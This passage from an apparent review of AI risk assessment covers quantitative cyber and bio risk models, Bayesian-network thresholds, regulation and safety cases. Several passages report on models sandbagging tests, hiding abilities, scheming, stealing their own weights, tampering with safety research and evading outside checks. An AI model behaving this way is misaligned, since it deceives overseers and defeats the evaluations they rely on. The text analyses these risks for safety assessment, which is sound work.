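The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert's value for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the starting figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. These look like lapses of attention, which are understandable in a task with 50 parts.

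Because experts are scarce and the work takes weeks or months, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates for the probabilities of steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human experts'. The other eight scenarios rely on these simulated experts, although one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

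In the models, AI at its October 2025 level increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and spying by states. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' written reasons, which mentioned AI tools slowing attackers down or misleading them. But part of the decrease is an error in the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates had. If most attacks cost $1 million and a few cost $100 million, replacing that spread with a narrow range around $1 million lowers the average even if AI changes nothing.

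The models also assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI and that defenders do not respond with new tools. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the results are useful for comparing risks and for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most.

Risks from biological weapons are even harder to estimate. Cybersecurity experts can consult databases of software flaws and reports of past break-ins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies SaferAI's approach to biology, notes that there is no comparable record of biological attacks, so experts must reason about attacks that have never happened.

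### Bayesian networks as thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows show which events affect the likelihood of others. Each event has a table giving its probability under every combination of its causes. SaferAI uses one to connect the parts of each attack scenario. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous.

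The case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. It covers how AI could make the messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and increase their number, and how AI could help defenders. SaferAI's model follows one attack from step to step, while this network represents defences as separate events, so an analyst can see how much a better mail filter would change the result. If the probability of serious harm exceeded a set threshold, the developer might have to pause the release or undergo an audit.

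A small network with invented numbers shows how a test result feeds into such a decision. An assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give phishing gangs serious help. If it would, the chance of more than $1 billion in extra losses within a year is 30%. Otherwise it is 5%, so the overall chance is 10%. The assessor then sets a test that 90% of seriously helpful models and 20% of other models would pass. If the model passes, the chance that it would give serious help rises to 53%, and the chance of the loss rises to 18%. A regulator that accepts at most a 15% chance of the loss would allow the release before the test but stop it after the model passed.

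Bayesian networks for real systems soon become hard to fill in. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

### What the numbers are good for

SaferAI's researchers argue that even rough figures help people find out where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have figures in mind that differ by a factor of ten. Events can also refute a figure, such as a predicted tenfold rise in the yearly damage from a type of attack. A regulator can compare a figure with a limit, as aviation regulators do with their limit of one in a billion.

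These models cannot currently support that comparison. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants pointed out that any model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so its total is probably too low. A total above the limit can therefore justify stopping a release, but a total below it cannot justify allowing one, because the omitted pathways might take the risk over the limit. Wisakanto and colleagues' list of aspects makes omissions less likely, but they accept that it cannot rule them out.

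The lack of a failure record is a bigger problem for some risks than for others. Cyberattacks happen daily, so analysts have a record to start from. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI note that the absence of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the rate. That limit is loose. By the rule for failure-free tests, thirty years without a certain kind of attack show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in ten years. The record also comes mostly from a time when attackers had no capable AI to help them.

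Critics of false precision have a good case against detailed models in particular. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worth having when the data are so poor, because it can make a result look exact while leaving it sensitive to guesses. Adding factors also adds pairs that might depend on each other, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection tools. Proponents respond by giving wide bands, as in PRA for AI, or a spread of outcomes instead of a single figure.

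They also argue that two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same protection as the most helpful. Reactor analysts defended their rankings in the same way, but in both cases the defence fails when the errors are uneven. In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed mostly about the number of attackers and the damage, so a protection that works by deterring attackers could easily be ranked too high or too low.

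A model that behaves differently when tested would mislead all three methods, since each relies on test results. Workshop participants listed this among their concerns, along with developers tuning models to do well on particular tests. A Bayesian network can at least include the possibility that a model detects the test and underperforms, though the assessor has to guess how often this would happen. In the phishing example, failing the test would lower the chance of serious help from 20% to 3%. If the assessor thinks a capable model would pass only half the time for this reason, a failure lowers the chance only to 14%.

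Proponents do not claim that probabilities are enough. Touzet and colleagues want AI to follow the approach they found in older industries, which combines fixed requirements that guarantee against the worst outcomes with probabilities for everything else. They concede that nobody can give such guarantees for today's models, because developers train them on data and cannot read their internal logic. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe.

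The analogy between general-purpose AI and nuclear power has a serious gap. When the NRC withdrew its support for the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk estimate, nuclear plants still had to meet fixed design rules. A regulator who lost confidence in a risk model for general-purpose AI would have much less to fall back on.

### How anyone could check such a model

Insurers check flood models against records of floods. AI risk models cannot be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop did not solve this problem, but it produced several partial checks.

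One way to test a risk model is to vary each input and see how much the risk estimate changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters little. Another is to check whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Both tests can expose a fragile model, but a model could pass them and still leave out the most important pathway to harm.

Experiments can test individual steps in a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give an AI model to some novices and not to others, then compare how many in each group complete a task, such as breaking into a test network. They can check the experts' estimate for that step against the result. Such studies need many participants to give precise results. If 30 of 100 novices succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage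 points, which is consistent with AI having no effect or doubling the success rate. Researchers also cannot recruit a state's best hackers for an experiment, and they can test only AI models that already exist.

Checking predictions against real cybercrime is possible in principle, but workshop participants warned that sources differ widely on the damage attacks cause, and that databases of software flaws usually do not record whether attackers used AI. These checks will also get harder, because analysts need to know how attackers perform without AI, and fewer attackers will work without it.

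They therefore suggested keeping a log of every assumption in a model, with its evidence and the modeller's confidence in it. Modellers would review the affected assumptions when a much stronger AI model is released or a new kind of attack is reported, since a fixed yearly update might come too late. The log would take little work to keep, and it would let an outside reviewer follow the calculation from beginning to end, which Lewis's panel could not do with the Reactor Safety Study.

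Many participants favoured building several models with different structures and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between the models would raise confidence in the result. But separately built models can share mistakes, as separately written programs did, and two teams that both start from MITRE ATT&CK will probably overlook the same new kind of attack. Simulated experts raise a similar concern because they are language models used to estimate the danger of language models.

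Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Participants warned against letting one organisation help build a developer's model and later audit it. They also suggested legal protection for developers who report a dangerous scenario before they have a remedy, because companies that could be sued for reporting have a reason to keep quiet.

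### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can follow a Code of Practice, which asks its signatories to model and estimate four systemic risks: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not say what they are. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop report, specialists have not agreed on this either. A company could cite PRA for AI's bands, SaferAI's simulations or something much simpler as state of the art, and a regulator would have no settled standard for rejecting any of them.

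California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their risk assessments and the protections tied to those thresholds. Jackson and colleagues describe the risks it covers as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore sets a minimum severity but no maximum acceptable probability. On PRA for AI's scale, an event just over either limit belongs to the second severity level, and its risk level could be anything from 0 to 5, depending on its probability.

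Few developers seem to have filled the gap. Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that published risk estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were mostly measurements of what models can do. Most attempts to quantify harm came from outside researchers. Two of them, Halstead and Righetti, estimated how much AI would raise the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic if it enabled more science students to make dangerous pathogens.

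By September 2026, the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks were still mostly qualitative, according to Jackson and colleagues. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. One company might interpret that as a 10% better chance of success and another as a tenfold increase, and both could truthfully report that their models had not reached the threshold.

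## General-purpose AI: safety cases and operating limits

The thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks describe what a model can do. Engineers from older safety industries would first ask about its intended use, since the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. They want to apply their existing methods to general-purpose AI: a stated purpose with stated limits, safeguards that an inspector can check, and a written safety argument that other people try to refute.

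### Assessing a use instead of a model

Khlaaf made a detailed proposal of this kind in 2023. She objects to hardware techniques and also points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer could review every line of the training software and still not know how the model will behave.

She also objects to treating safety as alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She sees alignment as a requirement, a statement of what the system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm it can do even when it does exactly what its designers wanted. For example, a requirement for a self-driving car might be to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane line if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than two metres per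 second squared. Making a system well behaved can also cause harm. One hazard Khlaaf identifies is the lasting mental distress of people who label hateful material so that a model can learn from it.

No aviation authority certifies a "generic" aircraft, and Khlaaf thinks it equally unproductive to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. She would have developers and their customers define an operational design domain for each use. A car's domain lists roads and weather. For AI she proposes five headings, and assessors consider how the entries under them could combine to cause harm. One of her worked examples is a program that classifies skin lesions:

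| Column | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training images do not properly represent some groups of patients |
| Trigger | Somebody uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| People involved | End user |
| Part of the system where the harm arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset affected | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign |
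| Risk index | 2B |

The 2 stands for "critical" severity, one step below catastrophic, and the B for "probable", the second highest of five likelihood categories. Assessors should then choose a mitigation, such as collecting more images of darker skin, rate the hazard again, and repeat these steps until no undesirable risk remains. The example leaves the columns for these steps empty.

The row lists a fixable cause that an average accuracy score would hide. The B rating, for "probable", is harder to defend. Khlaaf puts likelihood estimation outside the scope of her paper, and the row leaves unclear whether "probable" refers to one patient, one clinic or the product's whole life.

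The choice matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a clinic uses the classifier on 10,000 patients a year, that 2,000 of them have dark skin, and that 1% of these 2,000 have skin cancer. The classifier misses 40% of cancers on dark skin, so each dark-skinned patient has a 0.4% chance of a missed cancer, which falls in Khlaaf's "occasional" band of 0.1% to 10%. But the clinic will miss about eight of these cancers a year, so for the clinic the hazard is almost certain. If better training images cut the miss rate to 15%, the clinic would miss about three. Each patient's risk would fall to 0.15%, which is still "occasional", so an assessor who looked only at the rating would see no improvement.

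### Safeguards outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, begin with the whole system, including the people who use it, because many accidents happen when parts that work as specified interact in unexpected ways. They then ask how rare each harm must be. They call assurance weak if it supports a failure rate of about one in 1,000, modest at one in a million, and strong at one in a billion, the level for fatal aircraft accidents. They suggest one in a trillion for threats to humanity's existence.

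AI developers mostly look for serious dangers by red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far too weak for the risks that developers themselves describe. Their view is reasonable, because even if red teamers' attempts were a fair sample of real use, 1,000 attempts without a harmful result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 330 uses lead to harm.

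Engineers reach the higher levels by understanding a design well enough to be confident that it contains no dangerous fault. Nobody understands a trained model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted component and put guards around it. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The bank can make the model attach a reason to each refusal, for example that it would have approved the loan if the applicant earned $5,000 more. An ordinary program can then compare the reason with the bank's written policy and block any decision that conflicts with the policy, without the bank needing to know how the model reached its answer.

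Developers prefer to build protections into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this but give it little credit, because the protection depends on the same interpretation of the situation as the answer it is supposed to check. Training may also leave many rare faults. They borrow an example from Koopman, a vehicle-safety specialist, that compares two systems, each of which fails about once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and the second has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, testers will have seen nearly every fault in the first system and can repair them. They will have seen about 1% of the faults in the second, so repairing those would hardly change its failure rate.

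An outside guard can be an ordinary program if it only has to check a loan against a policy, but one that has to recognise a pedestrian or dangerous chemistry advice probably needs AI too. If that guard learned from data similar to the model's, it may fail on the same requests, much as the forklift's driver and camera both missed people in a dark aisle.

A human reviewer can make the same mistake as a machine, or a different one. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the 1989 British Midland crash at Kegworth, in which a fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. In the earlier versions of the Boeing 737 that the pilots knew, smoke in the cabin would have pointed to the right engine. They shut that one down, although several instruments correctly showed that the fault was in the left engine. The left engine then gave out, and 47 people died. A clinician or programmer reviewing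 an AI's work may likewise begin with a wrong idea of what the AI is doing and see only what fits it.

### Building a case and attacking it

Guards and tests become evidence in a safety case. The templates in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) use a notation that divides a case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

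Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published a template for a safety case about cyber misuse, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. The template's top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system, even without safeguards, would not help attackers who use conventional methods in any realistic setting, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an *inability* case, because it rests on the model being unable to do the harm. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and argues that safeguards would prevent it.

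Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. Suppose the evidence is a test in which the model solved none of the hacking tasks. A reviewer might object that the testers allowed too few attempts, that real attackers would connect the model to better tools, or that the model held back on purpose. For each defeater, the developer has to refute it with further evidence, change the system or the claim, or record the remaining doubt and show that it is negligible.

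*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out Bloomfield and Rushby's method, also requires each piece of evidence to pass a threshold of credibility. An assessor can judge this by comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For example, a model's failure on hacking tests is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model might hide its abilities, which a developer can overlook by listing the result as evidence without making this comparison.

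In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, criticise the cyber template for supporting the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument to connect them. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases begin too late. Most justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. By contrast, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in that process.

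The York team sketched an alternative. Its top claim is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazards, a model that helps somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the developer has to show controls during development, at release and afterwards. For example, a developer might limit what the model learns about weapons, train it to refuse requests for help building them, and then monitor its use.

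This structure would expose a developer who had done nothing until the final tests, but it doesn't settle how much control is enough. As an example of reducing a risk, the York team cites a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research found cut the rate of scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer could then accept the rest as residual risk. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often the model has an opportunity to scheme and what it could do if it did. The team acknowledges that multiplying probability by severity breaks down when the harm is the end of humanity, and suggests the British test of reasonable practicability instead. That test needs a maximum tolerable level of risk, which nobody has set for general-purpose AI.

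### Putting a number on confidence

Few safety cases prove their top claim beyond doubt, so an executive or regulator will want to know how confident to be in it. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence with trust in a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny all day, and such forecasts have been right 19 times in 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the claim.

They tried to calculate a similar figure for a fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. One rule multiplies the confidence in each part, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other subtracts the total doubt from 100%, which gives a lower limit however the parts are related. Under either rule, each part needed about 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%, because 0.993⁷ is 0.952 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. With 90% confidence in each part,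 which would be high for a judgment about what hackers will do next year, the first rule gives 48% and the second gives 30%. A complete case would be much larger than this fragment.

Several independent arguments for the same claim would increase confidence in it. Two with 90% confidence each would leave only 1% doubt, but arguments about one model are usually not fully independent because they share tests and assumptions, as the reactor's pumps shared a design. Even 95% confidence is not very useful for claims about catastrophic harm. By the worst-case reasoning described for Sizewell B, the remaining 5% doubt would far outweigh a claimed yearly chance of disaster of one in 10,000.

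Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aviation combines confidence in a design with test results to justify further flying. A test without failures supports, on its own, only an even chance of another failure-free run of the same length. But an assessor who is already 95% sure that the system contains no faults can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as were tested. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, and each year without failures then supports more flight hours the next year. The 95% confidence comes from understanding the design. There is no comparable basis for such confidence in a language model, whose software and users also change from year to year.

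Practitioners who write safety cases mostly avoid numerical measures of confidence. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, recruited through the researchers' own professional contacts. The most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. The practitioners were wary of numerical methods, with some reason. The paper describes how Graydon and Holloway had earlier tried to reproduce the worked examples behind published methods for calculating confidence. Their attempt mostly failed or produced implausible results.

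Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise worthwhile, because estimating the confidence in each part led them to improve the case and shows a developer which doubts to tackle first. It also makes a weak case easier to recognize. Without the estimates, a reader who sees seven well-written sections may not notice that together they justify only about 50% confidence in the conclusion.

### Arguing for safety or reporting risk

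Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to find an argument. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects this to distort the thinking of developers' own staff, especially since a company would probably carry on even if the argument failed. He proposes that companies instead publish a risk report that collects evidence for and against danger, including past incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts would review the report.

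Greenblatt considers the main reply, that the developer should bear the burden of proof. This matters when evidence is scarce. The public learns from a failed safety case that the company cannot show its model to be safe, but learns from a thin risk report that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, when the company controls most of the evidence. Greenblatt accepts that the burden belongs on developers, but he expects them to meet it with bad safety cases and doubts that a badly argued case would be enough to make anyone act. He would include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise.

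Feakins and colleagues recognise the complaint, which safety engineers have long made about their own field. They use "paper safety" for a case that only confirms a decision already made. Their remedy is to gather evidence about hazards throughout development, and the search for defeaters serves the same purpose. A case that outsiders have seriously challenged would contain much of what Greenblatt wants in a risk report. The remedy does not address his point about incentives, because good practice has little effect on a company that will release the model whatever the reviewers conclude.

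Anthropic's first attempt combined the two forms. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a 60-page "sabotage risk report" on the company's model Claude Opus 4. Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, explained that the company avoided the term "safety case" because in other fields it implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety lacks.

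His team had planned to argue separately that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it was not inclined to attempt it, and that Anthropic would catch any attempt. None of these arguments was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, the model could do "quite scary things". The team was fairly sure that the model had no hidden malicious goals but could not rule out rare lapses. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring they would need. The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research, and argued that the risk from each was low.

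An internal team wrote a critique, and METR, a non-profit with no financial ties to Anthropic, reviewed a fuller version of the report. Both disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low. The work also had practical results, such as revealing that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways. But it took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people. The report appeared half a year after the model went on sale in May 2025, too late to inform the decision to release it.

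### A model with unlimited uses

Khlaaf's method needs a list of uses, which a general-purpose model does not come with. Khlaaf, Bloomfield and Rushby broadly agree that nobody can assure such a model in the abstract and that somebody has to assess each application. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide the technical connections customers need to attach their own guards.

Customers would also need information they do not have. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried the approach on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They studied the risk that the agent might scheme. RobotCorp's safety case depended on a safety case for the agent itself, much as a reactor's safety case depends on data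 about its pumps. The team could adapt one that Google DeepMind had published, but AI developers do not generally supply customers with a safety case.

The team raised three objections to its own case, all about timing. RobotCorp might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the case was still supposed to hold, and robots already shipped might contain unsafe code. Lee and colleagues add that suppliers can update a model without notice. The limits on RobotCorp's use would therefore have to specify the model version as well as the task, and the company would have to reassess the case after each update.

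Stated operating limits restrain only people who accept them. A self-driving car can be built to stay within its operational design domain, but a criminal who wants help with ransomware will ignore a document that restricts a chatbot to health advice, and the harm then comes from the model doing its job well. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this kind of hazard, and their protections against it are mostly outside the AI, such as surveillance, restricted access to dangerous materials, antidotes and better-defended targets. Operating limits can therefore help a hospital judge the safety of its own chatbot, but a company that sells a model to the public still has to estimate what its worst customers could do with it, and needs risk models like SaferAI's as evidence in its safety case.

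### Borrowed methods and borrowed authority

The first proposals for AI safety cases cited their use in other industries. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), noted that six British industries used them, and Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), pointed to nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. Feakins and colleagues respond that this is a reason to adopt safety cases for AI only if the techniques that made them work elsewhere are adopted too. For instance, they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could turn good arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases were meant to give developers an alternative to such standards.

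In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that AI engineers are often unaware of the principles of dependable systems and talk instead about making models "trustworthy" and "aligned". They consider aligning an opaque model intractable and want the field to pursue "safe use of AI" before "safe AI". Khlaaf warns that terms borrowed from other fields can give a false sense of security. For example, red teaming in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and resist a simulated attack, but AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which she would call stress testing.

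Lee and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, think the older methods cannot be applied unchanged to general-purpose AI. A traditional safety case is based on the assumptions that engineers built the system to a specification, know how its parts behave and get the same output from the same input. But developers of a language model discover many of its abilities only after training. There is also often no agreed right answer to test the model against, so a developer can show only that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. They propose safety case templates that developers keep updating as they learn more about a model.

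Safety engineers and AI researchers agree that nobody can predict in detail what a large model will do. Safety engineers conclude that safeguards should be built around the model. AI researchers reply that this leaves the hardest cases unsolved, because a safeguard that checks open-ended advice needs much of the understanding that the model lacks or conceals. Each view can be right for different uses. A bank can check every loan against a written policy, but no written policy covers everything a research assistant might be asked to do.

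Bloomfield and Rushby weaken their position by calling the threat from superhuman AI remote and attention to it a distraction. In 2025 they thought current technology was a long way from real intelligence, partly because they believed language models had no explicit model of the world. AI has advanced a great deal since. Their case for outside checks does not depend on that forecast. A more capable model needs such checks more, although it may also be better at evading them.

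Language models can now write a fluent safety case that nobody at the company understands, which is a new form of the problem of paper safety. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should also sign a personal statement of understanding. The signer would have to explain the case, reason from it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For example, an executive at RobotCorp might have to predict, without help, which robots would be affected if the agent turned out to have hidden a flaw in last month's code. The team devised tests for each ability but has not yet tried them on anyone.
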